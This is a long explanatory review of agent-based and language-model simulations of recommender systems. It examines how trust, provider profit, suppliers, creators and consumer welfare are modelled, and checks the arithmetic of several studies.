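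Profit-first earns about 4.5 per film over the 400 most profitable films, so it could match consumer-first's profit while selling little more than half as many films. Its true shortfall without social media was probably small, so the case against it is weaker than it would appear from the 26% figure, at least over 1,000 steps. But by step 1,000 its profit per step was well below its starting level, and Jannach and Leitner expect consumer-first to pull ahead if the simulation continues.

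### A recommender that already knows people's tastes

The model sets Ana's enjoyment of a film to the provider's prediction plus a little noise, so the recommender is accurate by design. Ghanem and colleagues defend this by citing the success of collaborative filtering in practice. Commercial success shows that collaborative filtering's predictions are useful, but not that they are accurate to within about 0.3 stars.

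The errors are much larger on real ratings. The *Getting Started* guide for Surprise, the software library that Ghanem and colleagues used, shows an RMSE of about 0.93 stars for the same type of algorithm on another MovieLens dataset with about 100,000 ratings. Some of that error comes from people rating inconsistently, so the error in predicting their enjoyment is probably smaller.

This difference strongly affects trust. If a film's predicted rating is half a star above Ana's threshold and errors follow a normal distribution, the film will disappoint her about 5% of the time if the spread is 0.3 and about 30% of the time if it is 0.93. Larger errors would therefore reduce trust under consumer-first and consumer-biased. They might raise it under profit-first, because most of that strategy's films fall below the threshold and larger errors would turn more of them into pleasant surprises.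 Assuming small errors probably makes strategies based on predicted ratings look better than they would on a real service.

It also affects what the recommender learns. Each rating Ana submits is the provider's own prediction with some noise added. At a consumption probability of 0.8, the 610 consumers submit about 49 such ratings per step, or nearly 49,000 in a full run, compared with about 101,000 real ratings at the start. Each recalculation changes the predictions, and Ana's "true" tastes change with them.

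A provider in this model can't persistently misjudge a consumer the way the recommender misjudged Dan's liking for humour in the earlier example. If the provider predicts that Dan will dislike farces, he does dislike them. The model therefore can't reproduce the slower learning that Zhang and colleagues found when consumers relied heavily on recommendations.

Researchers can avoid this by generating tastes separately. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) describes a simulation that creates true preferences, produces incomplete records from them, and trains recommenders on those records. A similar simulation of the film service would show how much of the gain in trust remains when the provider makes realistic mistakes.

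### Expectations that fall as the best films run out

The model never recommends a film that a consumer has already watched, and it adds no new films to the catalogue. The satisfaction threshold depends on the films that remain, so it falls as a consumer watches the best ones.

Ana's top quarter of the 9,742 films initially contains about 2,436. After she has watched the 800 with the highest predicted ratings, the top quarter of the remaining films extends to about the 3,035th in the original order, so a film that was only in her top 31% at the start can now satisfy her. Under profit-first, the films she watches match her tastes no better than the average film, so her threshold hardly changes.

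This makes it easier to maintain trust under the consumer-first and consumer-biased strategies. The effect is modest when Ana expects a film from the top quarter, because after 800 films the provider can still offer some that would have met her original threshold. The effect is much stronger at $\psi$ = 0.95, because the top 5% of the original catalogue contains only about 487 films. A consumer who watched one of these on 80% of steps would run out in about 610 steps. With a fixed threshold, even a perfect recommender would then disappoint her most of the time.

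In the model's equations, watching excellent films lowers the threshold by removing them from the list. Real expectations might rise instead, as a long run of excellent recommendations could lead Ana to expect more from the next one. Jannach and Leitner say that consumers' past experiences determine their expectations, which sounds closer to this.

Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that catalogues change and suggest adding and removing films in later versions. New releases would slow the fall in the threshold and give the consumer-first strategy more good films to recommend. The net effect on trust is therefore hard to predict, especially if consumers also prefer films because they are new.

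### Profits that are unrelated to taste

Because the profits are random, Ana's favourite films are on average as profitable as any others. About one film in six earns more than 3.5, so her 1,000 best matches should include about 160 of these. The consumer-biased strategy can increase profit by recommending them early, while still matching her tastes closely.

If well-liked films also tended to be more profitable, considering profit would bring less benefit. For example, if Ana's favourites earned an average of 3.0, consumer-first would already earn as much per film as consumer-biased did in the simulation. Profit-first would also do less damage, because its films would suit people better than random ones. The simulation's random profits would then exaggerate the advantage of mixing profit into the ranking.

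In other cases, the items that consumers value more may be less profitable. Ghanem and colleagues mention that film services may pay higher royalties for recent releases, which consumers may value more. They also cite a study by Hinz and Eckert, who found that video-on-demand recommendations could be particularly profitable when they replaced low-margin blockbusters with high-margin niche titles.

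In that case, the mixed strategies could do better or worse. Consumer-first would earn less than 2.5 per film, leaving more room for improvement, but fewer films would be both profitable and well liked. Profit-first would probably lose trust faster, because its films would suit people less well than random ones. Ghanem and colleagues plan to study such correlations, and a provider could learn a lot by comparing margins and ratings in its own catalogue.

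### Consumers who can't leave or shop around

In the simulation, a consumer who loses trust in the service watches less but never cancels. This favours the balanced and profit-first strategies, which keep earning from people who might have left a real service. The effect could be large, because if one in 1,000 of the remaining consumers left at each step, only about 37% would be left after 1,000 steps.

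Consumers also have no rival service to compare this one with. A competitor would probably make low trust more damaging to the provider, since consumers would leave more readily if they had a better alternative. Ghanem and colleagues propose versions with several providers and with consumers who can quit. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a different simulation, in which consumers can periodically switch recommenders.

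The model also puts the balanced and profit-first strategies at a disadvantage by letting consumers watch only films from their recommendation lists. On a real site, Ana could stop trusting the list, search for a title herself and still earn the provider a profit. The model counts all such sales as lost, so it probably exaggerates the damage that poor recommendations do in a shop where most people search for what they want. This may not hold for a subscription service, where people can also search but may eventually cancel.

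The provider also can't change its strategy when consumption falls. Ghanem and colleagues suggest that real providers would notice a decline and try to rebuild trust. That would limit the losses from the profit-first strategy if the provider acted early enough. Jannach and Leitner describe Choi and Nazareth's model of trust after online security failures, in which moderate efforts usually restored trust, but slowly, and weak efforts didn't bring customers back. Recovery would probably be slow in this simulation too, judging by Ana's 440 films.

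### Measuring what consumers gain

Ghanem and colleagues conclude that a provider can take profit into account without significantly reducing consumers' satisfaction. They base this on trust and the consumption probability, which they consider a good proxy for satisfaction. But trust mostly measures how often, and by how much, films exceed a threshold, and it can fail to reflect a steady loss of enjoyment.

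Suppose the threshold stays at 3.8 and Ana watches 500 films that she enjoys at 4.6. Each adds 0.64 to $\alpha$, and her trust rises from 0.667 to 0.89. If she enjoys them at 4.4 instead, each adds 0.36 and her trust rises to 0.84. Both results look like a success for the consumer, although she enjoys every film 0.2 stars less in the second case. The simulation already calculates enjoyment each time somebody watches a film, so reporting the average would show how much enjoyment consumers lose under each strategy.

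This doesn't affect the profit results, but it probably makes the consumer-biased strategy look slightly better for consumers than it is. Consumption is an even less direct measure of consumer benefit, because people may watch more without being better off. This is less of a problem in the model than on a real service, since simulated consumers have no habits or autoplay to keep them watching.

In the model's description, consumers pay for each film, but the paper's conclusion refers to a flat-rate subscription. If people pay per film, it is odd that they never consider the price. If they pay a flat rate, an extra film brings in no extra fee and may cost the provider a royalty, so the provider's income depends mainly on how many people stay subscribed. The model's profit per film is therefore easier to interpret as pay-per-view. With a subscription, it would matter much more that consumers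 in the model cannot cancel.

The model also leaves out the films' suppliers, except through the random profit attached to each film. A distributor can't withdraw a film that the service never recommends, or ask for a higher royalty on one it promotes heavily. Universität Klagenfurt's *Investigating Longitudinal Effects of Online Recommendations with Agent-Based Simulation* (2020), the summary of an early talk on the project, included the long-run profits of these suppliers alongside those of the service, but the published model covers only the service and its consumers.

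## Which stakeholders' goals can be modelled together

Other simulations include suppliers but usually leave out the provider's profit. A recommender can also affect people who neither use it nor supply its items, such as songwriters and the owners of concert venues.

### Six kinds of stakeholder

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people and organisations with a stake in a recommender into six types. Most of the examples below come from the paper's hypothetical music-streaming service, and the last comes from job recommendation. The paper calls suppliers "providers" and the business that runs the recommender the "system", so the table translates its terms.

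| Type | Example | Goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Supplier | Musical artist or record label | Income, a larger audience | Revenue, exposure, listener feedback |
| Provider | Streaming service | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, customer retention |
| Upstream | Songwriter | Royalties, recognition | Royalties, inclusion in playlists |
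| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, planning its schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales |
| Third party | Agency that enforces fair hiring | No discrimination | Compliance with the law |

Upstream stakeholders contribute to an item without supplying it themselves, and downstream stakeholders are affected by what consumers choose. Some stakeholders can be hard to classify. For example, Burke and colleagues list artists as upstream in one place but treat them as suppliers elsewhere. "Supplier" fits their definitions better because the service recommends the artist's recording.

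Stakeholders' goals can conflict even when they want the same thing, such as income. A streaming service might earn more by favouring popular songs, but this makes it harder for little-known artists to build an audience. Providers rarely discuss such conflicts in public, although Burke and colleagues found a note on Spotify's website that the cost of content may influence some recommendations.

An artist who wants a larger audience gains little if the service recommends her songs only to existing fans. Burke and colleagues therefore suggest measuring this supplier's goal by dividing the number of new listeners who play a recommended song to the end by the size of the artist's existing audience. A singer with 200 regular listeners who reaches 50 new ones scores 50/200 = 0.25. A star with 2 million regular listeners who reaches 100,000 new ones scores only 0.05, but probably needs the help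 less. If the service recommends the singer only to her 200 fans, her score is 0, even if her plays rise.

Standard datasets contain little or no information about anyone except consumers, so researchers simulating suppliers' incomes usually have to invent the payments, as Ghanem and colleagues did with the profit on each film.

### Weights, limits and separate scores

Once a researcher has a score for each group, there are several ways to compare recommenders. Suppose a streaming service has tested three, and has put each result on a scale from 0 to 100:

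| Recommender | Listeners | Profit | Emerging artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| C | 65 | 55 | 60 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A wins with 63 points to 61 for each of the others. Moving 0.1 from listeners to profit makes B the winner, with 62 points to A's 60. Moving 0.1 from listeners to emerging artists instead makes C the winner, with 60.5 points to A's 59 and B's 55. The total doesn't show how much the result depends on the weights, or that B's profit makes up for doing almost nothing for emerging artists. The result also depends on the scales of the scores. In the film-service model, equal weights on ratings and profit favoured profit because profits varied more.

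The service could instead set a limit, such as a score of at least 30 for emerging artists, and choose the recommender that listeners like best among those that meet it. That rules out B and selects A. With a limit of 50, it would select C. The threshold of 4.5 stars in Jannach and Adomavicius's offline test was a limit of this kind, since the provider sought profit only among films that passed it. A limit protects a group from very poor results, but it ignores any improvement above the minimum, so a recommender that scored 31 for artists would be treated the same as one that scored 90.

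Reporting the scores separately, as in the table, keeps these differences visible, but someone still has to choose a recommender, and they may do so without stating their priorities. None of the three is worse than another on every goal, so the service can't rule any out as clearly inferior. Each score may also be an average that hides differences within a group. A score of 40 for emerging artists could mean that most of them gained a few listeners, or that one became famous and the rest gained no listeners.

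*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users, suppliers and other affected people should help design and evaluate recommenders, rather than only take part in studies of designs chosen by others. This would give artists a say in the weight or limit that applies to them. Artists and listeners could still want different numbers, so it wouldn't remove the conflict.

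### A market with two recommenders

A recommender may not have to satisfy everybody if people can choose between several. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* tests this idea with a simulator called SMORES, in which different businesses can recommend items from the same catalogue. The simulation has 600 consumers, based on people in a MovieLens dataset, and ten suppliers. Nine suppliers each offer 100 randomly selected films, and the tenth offers only Westerns.

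About 10% of the consumers like Westerns. The researchers multiplied these consumers' interest in Westerns by four and divided everyone else's by four to exaggerate the difference between the two groups. A mainstream recommender covers all genres, and a niche one covers only Westerns.

Each simulated day, every consumer receives five recommendations and clicks on one. A consumer's utility is the average match between their genre preferences and the five films. At the end of each 30-day cycle, consumers can switch recommender, and the simulation runs for 60 cycles. The researchers compared three arrangements:

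- Everyone uses the mainstream recommender.
- Consumers consider switching when their utility falls below a threshold.
- Consumers use a rule that encourages them to try both recommenders before settling on the better one.

A supplier gains 0.10 each time one of its films appears on a list and pays a fee of 0.01, leaving 0.09. It gains 0.40 from each click and pays 0.10, leaving 0.30. A supplier whose films appear 200 times and receive 30 clicks therefore has a utility of

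$$200 \times 0.09 + 30 \times 0.30 = 18 + 9 = 27$$

Two thirds of this comes from displays, so a supplier can do well in the model even if people mostly ignore its films.

When only the mainstream recommender was available, fans of Westerns had much lower utility than other consumers, and the niche supplier did much worse than the other nine. Letting people switch recommenders greatly improved the fans' results under both switching rules. Mainstream consumers lost a little on average, probably because some of them tried the niche recommender and got poor recommendations. The niche supplier gained, by an amount that varied between runs, and the mainstream suppliers lost.

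The paper concludes that the arrangement with two recommenders is "better for both providers and consumers", using "providers" to mean suppliers. The arrangement is better for the niche supplier but not for the other nine.

The other suppliers' losses result partly from a rule that consumers must click on a film every day, even if they dislike the whole list. If each film belongs to one supplier, each consumer generates 5 × 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.75 of supplier utility per day, and all 600 consumers generate 450. This total is the same however good the recommendations are, so the niche supplier can gain only what the others lose.

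The same arithmetic shows why switching made the suppliers more equal. If all 60 fans of Westerns use the niche recommender and nobody else does, they generate 60 × 0.75 = 45 per day for the niche supplier. That is a tenth of the total, exactly an equal share among ten suppliers. The share would be smaller if the supplier had 30 fans and larger if it had 120.

Because clicks are compulsory, the niche supplier also gains when consumers try its recommender and dislike it. If each of the 540 mainstream consumers spends one 30-day cycle there, they generate 540 × 30 × 0.75 = 12,150 for the niche supplier. The 60 fans take nine cycles to generate as much. This probably explains why the niche supplier gained more under the rule that encourages consumers to experiment. The researchers call the compulsory click a limitation and expect the mainstream suppliers to lose less if consumers can decline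 to click.

### Taking a profile to another recommender

A person who switches recommender may have to start again without the history that made the old one useful. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie and Canel, 2025) uses SMORES to compare four policies for handling this history, or profile. It bases the consumers on a larger MovieLens dataset, takes horror as the niche genre, and uses real film studios as suppliers. Consumers have the option of choosing nothing, and a supplier's utility is its number of clicks.

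| What happens to the profile | Niche consumers' utility | Mainstream consumers' utility | Niche suppliers' clicks | Mainstream suppliers' clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching (baseline) | 0.246 | 0.413 | 68 | 13,712 |
| Stays with the old recommender | 0.525 | 0.421 | 286 | 12,719 |
| Old recommender deletes it | 0.508 | 0.423 | 298 | 15,320 |
| Moves to the new recommender | 0.501 | 0.417 | 550 | 14,193 |
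| Both recommenders can use it | 0.511 | 0.422 | 660 | 14,994 |

Niche consumers' utility at least doubled under every policy, and mainstream consumers' utility hardly changed. Mainstream suppliers lost about 7% of their clicks under one policy but gained between 4% and 12% under the other three. Suppliers as a whole could now gain, because better lists could lead people to click more often.

McKinnie and Canel suggest that the earlier losses may have come from counting displays. In the first simulation, a mainstream supplier benefited whenever its film appeared on the list of someone who wanted a Western, and it lost that benefit when the person left. This explanation is plausible, but the new simulation also differed in its data, algorithm and option to choose nothing, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. McKinnie and Canel call the results preliminary and didn't test their statistical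 significance.

Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) found that the losses returned in a larger follow-up, *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*. They tested the same four policies on films, books and video games, using three recommendation algorithms on each dataset, and ran each of the 36 combinations with five random seeds. They again measured suppliers' utility in clicks.

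| Group | Combinations in which it gained | Range of changes from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Niche consumers | 35 of 36 | −4% to +192% |
| Mainstream consumers | 7 of 36 | −26% to +4% |
| Niche suppliers | 23 of 36 | −63% to +357% |
| Mainstream suppliers | 2 of 36 | −35% to +3% |

Buhayh and colleagues conclude that a choice of recommender almost always benefits suppliers, especially those serving unusual tastes. Their figures support this for most niche suppliers of films and games, but not for mainstream suppliers. Niche suppliers of books lost in 10 of 12 combinations. The niche genre, fantasy and paranormal fiction, already made up a third of the books. Its suppliers did about as well as the others before the niche recommender arrived, so they had much less to gain from it.

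Niche consumers generally gained most when the new recommender could not see their old profile. For video games, one algorithm raised their utility by 192% under both policies that kept profiles separate, but only by 22% or 28% when consumers could take their profiles with them. Buhayh and colleagues attribute this to curious visitors with mainstream tastes, whose histories fill the niche recommender's data with choices that reveal little about what niche consumers want.

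In both follow-ups, a consumer's utility measures how well a list matches their preferred genres. A recommender that shows only horror films will score well with horror fans, even if the films are poor or much alike. The large gains show that a specialist can serve a neglected taste, but they may overstate how much happier people would be using one every day.

### Creators who change what they make

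The suppliers in SMORES offer the same items throughout, but a video creator who sees that sports clips get more views may stop making travel videos. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models creators who choose what to make while a recommender shows each person the $K$ most relevant items.

Competition between creators can leave some people without content they want. Suppose 80 people like only sport, 20 like only travel, and the recommender shows each person one video. Creators earn 1 for each satisfied viewer. If two creators both make sports videos, they split the sports viewers and earn 40 each. Neither has a reason to switch to travel, which would earn only 20. The 20 travel viewers are left unsatisfied, although one creator of each type could satisfy everyone. With five sports creators, each earns only 16, so one of them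 gains by switching to travel.

Paying creators for views instead of satisfaction delays this change. The 20 travel fans still watch sport if nothing else is available, so five sports creators earn 20 each and none gains by switching to travel. Switching becomes worthwhile only when a sixth creator joins and reduces their earnings to about 16.7 each. As in SMORES, people have to choose something from the list, so it is profitable to show them things they don't want.

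Yao and colleagues measure the consumer welfare lost to competition between creators using the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total welfare divided by the total in the worst stable outcome of that competition. In the example with two creators, it is 100/80 = 1.25. They prove that the ratio is always below 2 if creators earn in proportion to how much people enjoy their content, so consumers lose less than half of the possible welfare. If creators earn according to views, the ratio can exceed 2, and in some cases it has no upper limit.

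A longer list improves the guarantee, as does more unpredictability in what people enjoy. The model gives a list the value

$$\beta \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\,\text{relevance}_i/\beta}$$

where relevance runs from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is the size of the part of a person's enjoyment that the recommender can't predict. With five recommendations and $\beta$ = 0.1, the upper limit on the price of anarchy is 1.84, so consumers keep at least 54% of the possible welfare. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the limit is 1.52 and they keep at least 66%.

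Part of this improvement comes from assuming that people can find something to enjoy on almost any list. At $\beta$ = 0.5, a list of five completely irrelevant items has a value of 0.5 × log 5 = 0.80, because the person picks whichever item happens to appeal at that moment. Replacing one of them with a perfect match raises the value only to 1.22. The guarantee is therefore most reassuring for services where people often enjoy things that nobody could have predicted, and less reassuring when someone wants something specific, such as a Portuguese lesson.

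Yao and colleagues also used MovieLens data to simulate creators who learned by trial and error over 1,000 rounds. The ratio was 1.10 with five creators and a suitable amount of experimentation, and 1.02 with 100 creators. The researchers could only approximate the best possible welfare, so the true ratios may be somewhat higher. Creators made more drama, the most popular genre, than was best for consumers, but their output became more varied as their number grew.

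In the version that rewards creators for consumers' enjoyment, the creators' total utility equals the consumers' total welfare by definition. The model therefore can't show a conflict between the two totals, although individual creators may still lose. It also assumes that creators can change their content at no cost. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* argues that constantly following popular tastes can be expensive for suppliers and make the market more homogeneous. The model doesn't count, for example, what a travel writer loses by having to become a sports reporter.

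### Keeping suppliers from leaving

Some suppliers can't adapt, and leave if too few people choose their items. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies how a recommender could keep these suppliers when their departure would harm consumers. Each supplier in the model leaves permanently if its engagement in any period falls below a minimum.

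In one example, there are six people and three suppliers, and each supplier needs two visitors per period to stay. An ordinary recommender sends everyone to their best match, so supplier 1 gets three visitors, supplier 2 gets two and supplier 3 gets one. With one choice of numbers, the six people receive a total value of 10.2 in the first period. Supplier 3 then leaves. Its only visitor gets no value from the remaining suppliers, so the total is 8.2 in every later period.

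A recommender that plans ahead moves one person from supplier 1 to supplier 2, and one from supplier 2 to supplier 3. Each of those two people loses 0.2, but all three suppliers survive and the total stays at 9.8 in each period. Over the two periods, consumers receive 19.6 instead of 18.4.

The recommender in this example has no goal of helping suppliers. It keeps supplier 3 only because consumers would lose more if that supplier left than they lose by keeping it. If supplier 3's visitor would have lost less than 0.4 by moving to supplier 2, the recommender would not have kept supplier 3 under the same calculation.

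Maximising total consumer value can also place most of the burden on one person. In another of their examples, a supplier has nine visitors but needs ten. With the same numbers as before, sending one more person there lets the nine keep a value of 0.1 each, but that person loses 0.8. The total rises by 0.1, so the recommender does it. Mladenov and colleagues show how to add a penalty for the largest individual loss, which makes such choices less likely.

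They tested the approach in larger simulations using RecSim. In one with both popular and niche topics, an average of 42 suppliers survived, compared with 34 under the ordinary recommender. Average consumer welfare rose from −5.68 to −3.40 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Welfare and supplier numbers also improved in simulations based on film ratings and Twitter accounts, though some of the consumers who had been best off did worse.

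These results assume that the recommender knows everyone's tastes and exactly how much engagement each supplier needs. A real provider would have to estimate both, and a supplier might exaggerate its needs to get more visitors. The suppliers also can't lower their quality, change topic or produce less before they leave, though Mladenov and colleagues list these responses as possible extensions. Combining this model with Yao and colleagues' model would be useful, because some niche creators might switch to popular topics before a provider noticed they were struggling.

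### Accepting a recommendation and benefiting from it

The models of suppliers mostly treat a consumer's choice, or a match with their tastes, as a benefit. This can be misleading when following a recommendation takes time or money. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates people who receive suggestions for places to visit after work. It defines the benefit of a trip as the person's enjoyment minus the cost of travel, including time, fuel and parking.

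In the simulation, the probability that a person accepts a suggestion is

$$0.52 + 0.40(T-0.5) - 0.40(A-0.5) + 0.18(S-0.5) + 0.015\,n$$

where $T$ is the person's trust in such services and $A$ is their desire to decide for themselves, both from 0 to 1. $S$ is the recommender's own score for the place, and $n$ is the number of suggestions the person has accepted before, up to five. The model keeps the result between 0.05 and 0.95.

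Suppose Ana has $T$ = 0.7 and $A$ = 0.4, has accepted five earlier suggestions, and sees a restaurant with a score of 0.9. She accepts with a probability of about 0.79. If her enjoyment of the restaurant is 0.8 and the journey subtracts 0.9, her net benefit is −0.1. A nearby café would have given her 0.4, which is 0.5 for enjoyment minus 0.1 for travel.

The formula includes neither her travel cost nor the café. Distance affects only some of the recommenders' scores, and with a fairly small weight. Her five earlier acceptances raise her probability by 0.075 even if all five trips were disappointing. In the film-service model, by contrast, bad experiences reduce trust.

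Uğurel and Yabe ran the simulation with 250 people for 60 days, and repeated it with five random seeds. They used the first 59 days to train the recommenders and measured the results on the last day. Compared with matched runs that had no recommender, ordinary recommendations left 43.8% of people better off and 39.7% worse off. A provider that counted every accepted suggestion as a success would not have detected this harm.

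They then tested two limits on what the recommenders could suggest. One allowed a suggestion only if the estimated probability of a net benefit was high enough. The other allowed it only if the expected loss compared with the person's best alternative was small enough. If no place passed, the recommender made no suggestion.

| Recommendations | Average net benefit | Worse off | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
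| None | 0.052 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| At least a 60% chance of a net benefit | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Limited expected loss | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The limits closed about half of the gap in average benefit between ordinary recommendations and those based on perfect knowledge of preferences. Uğurel and Yabe report roughly two thirds, but their figures give 49% and 53%. The limits also reduced the share of people harmed from 39.7% to 31.3%, a reduction of about 21% rather than the roughly 30% they report. The improvement is still substantial. Even perfect knowledge of preferences left many people worse off, partly because the recommender didn't account for the traffic its own suggestions could create.

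The percentages depend on invented travellers in an invented city, so they don't estimate how often a real map service harms its users. But they show that acceptance can be a poor measure of consumer value, particularly when people spend much of the time and effort before they find out whether they like the result.

### Combinations that researchers have simulated

The table compares these models with two from earlier sections. Each entry describes what the researchers measured, and a dash means they reported no result for that goal.

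| Model | Consumer value | Provider's profit | Reputation | Supplier income | Fairness | Wider social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem and colleagues | Trust and consumption | Profit from films watched | Share of positive posts | – | – | – |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Variety of consumption | – | – | Consumption of each item | Concentration across items | Similarity between people |
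| *Decoupled Recommender Systems* | Match with genre tastes | – | – | Displays and clicks, minus fees | Niche and mainstream groups | – |
| McKinnie and Canel; Buhayh and colleagues | Match with genre tastes | – | – | Clicks | Niche and mainstream groups | – |
| Yao and colleagues | Enjoyment of chosen items | – | – | Enjoyment or views | – | Range of genres produced |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Match with suppliers | – | – | Survival only | Largest individual loss | – |
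| Uğurel and Yabe | Enjoyment minus travel cost | – | – | – | Inequality between trips | – |

The models most often combine consumer value with some measure of suppliers' success, and several add fairness. None of the models in the table reports both the provider's profit and suppliers' income, even though the provider often decides how to divide revenue between itself and suppliers. Only the film-service model includes reputation, and none of the models shows whether treating suppliers badly would damage a provider's public image. Uğurel and Yabe simulate traffic congestion, but they use it to calculate travellers' costs and don't report its effects on anyone else.

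The provider's income would be fairly easy to add to SMORES, because the simulation already calculates the fees that each recommender collects. In the original version, however, the compulsory click would fix their total at 600 × (5 × 0.01 + 0.10) = 90 per day under any arrangement. A recommender could earn more by attracting consumers from its rival, but two bad recommenders would together earn as much as two good ones. To show how profit depends on satisfying consumers and suppliers, the simulation would have to let both groups leave.

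## Simulations whose agents are language models

The simulated consumers described so far follow formulas, so a film's description or reviews can't affect them unless the researcher first turns the text into numbers. Since 2023, researchers have also simulated consumers with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a 2026 survey by Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, counted about 30 papers on language-model agents in recommendation from 2024 and about 90 from 2025. The share that used the agents as simulated users rose from 13% to 25%.

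### From a formula to a prompt

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, build each consumer from four parts:

1. Profile: a language model reads a real person's purchase history and writes a first-person description of their interests, habits and reasons for buying.
2. Memory: the program stores every simulated choice and keeps the last five, with the reasons for them, ready for the next prompt.
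3. Reflection: every five rounds, the language model summarises the whole history and updates the profile, keeping the original description as an anchor.
4. Choice: the program sends a prompt containing the profile, the recent choices and descriptions of the recommended items. The language model returns one item and a reason.

Ana's profile might say that she likes tense war films and finds farces tiresome. The prompt would add that she has just watched three war films, then describe five new films. The language model might choose a heist film because Ana wants a break from war films, although nobody wrote a rule for this. In the film-service model, she decided whether to watch based on a trust score.

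The language model therefore replaces the choice model, and sometimes also the rules for rating items and updating tastes. The researcher still decides how many items to show, whether Ana can decline them all and when she stops. For example, agents in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) have a fatigue limit of 30 points. In the sample sessions, turning a page uses 2 points and watching and rating a film uses 10. The language model picks the films, but the settings strongly affect how much an agent does. Agents assigned low, medium and high activity clicked on an average of 3.2, 4.0 and 5.8 films, respectively.

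*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) introduced Agent4Rec, an early example with 1,000 agents based on people in the MovieLens-1M dataset. The agents receive films a page at a time, watch and rate some of them, decide when to leave, and then answer interview questions about the experience.

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an environment where the recommender is also an agent. The simulated user can give the recommender instructions, such as to show fewer war films, and the two interact over many turns. The environment is designed to maximise user retention, which is mainly the provider's goal.

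### Generative and traditional recommenders over 15 rounds

Yang and colleagues used their agents to study information cocoons, in which a recommender learns from its own recommendations and shows people an ever narrower range of items. They compared two kinds of recommender. A traditional one gives each product its own ID and scores the products directly. A generative one represents each product as a short sequence of codes and predicts the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. A pen's codes might be 12–85–7, where the first covers a broad group of products and the later ones narrow it down.

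The simulation used Amazon review data, with 4,905 agents choosing among 2,420 office products and 19,412 agents choosing among 11,924 toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw five recommendations and had to choose one, and then the recommender retrained. The agents used Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. The average person started with about 11 real interactions for office products or 9 for toys, so by the end the agents' choices made up roughly 60% of the training records.

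The table shows the Jaccard index of two users' recommendation lists, which measures how much the lists overlap, and the Gini coefficient of how often each toy appeared on a list.

| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini, toys: first round | Gini, toys: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
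| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

For office products, users' lists overlapped less with the generative recommenders. An overlap of 0.223 means two users share about 1.8 of their five items, while 0.064 means they share about 0.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to cocoons.

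The results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four, and both generative recommenders ended with more concentrated exposure than either traditional one. The generative recommenders' Gini coefficients rose less because they were already above 0.9 in the first round. A supplier of obscure toys would probably have done best under Mamba4Rec. TIGER had both the least overlap and the highest Gini coefficient. This is possible because overlap depends mostly on items shown to very many people, while the Gini coefficient also reflects items that nobody sees.

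Yang and colleagues also measured how evenly each list of five was spread over product categories. This variety usually declined, most sharply in the early rounds under the traditional recommenders. The exception was OneRec on toys, where variety at the finest category level stayed about 50% above its starting value.

TIGER increasingly concentrated its recommendations on a few broad groups of products, identified by the first code, but still recommended different products within those groups. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell by 54% for the first code but by only 13% for the third.

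Larger versions of OneRec kept more variety. In the last round for toys, a version with 3 billion parameters used 129 of the 256 possible first codes, while one with 0.5 billion used 63. The difference was smaller for office products. OneRec is built on a language model, so its size may account for some of the advantage that Yang and colleagues attribute to generating codes.

Variety also depends on how the codes are made. Codes based on purchase patterns reduced TIGER's variety on office products more than codes based on product descriptions did, but for OneRec on toys, they preserved more variety in the finer codes.

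The simulation has no run without recommendations. In the study by Barlacchi and colleagues, consumption became less varied even in such a run, where nobody followed the recommender. The same could happen here, especially because each prompt reminds the agent of its last five choices. All four recommenders faced the same kind of agent, so the study can compare them, but it can't show how much of the narrowing the recommenders caused. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not calibrate the agents against real shoppers. They warn against treating the results as estimates of real cocoons.

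### Agreement with real tests and real shoppers

Bougie and colleagues compared their agents with real behaviour. Their simulator, ContextSim, gives each agent a daily schedule that determines when, where and why it looks at recommendations, as well as its mood and budget. They also trained the language model to explain why real people had made particular choices.

One test used OPeRA, a dataset of real online shopping sessions. The simulator had to predict a shopper's next action exactly, including which product or button they clicked or what they typed. ContextSim was right 35.4% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the next-best simulator, 23.1% for Agent4Rec and 21.5% for GPT-4.1 without a special simulator. The test is strict, because a shopper could sensibly have clicked something else. But if errors were independent, ContextSim would reproduce three actions in a row only about 4% of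 the time. Its agents therefore predict a particular person's actions poorly, even if their averages are realistic.

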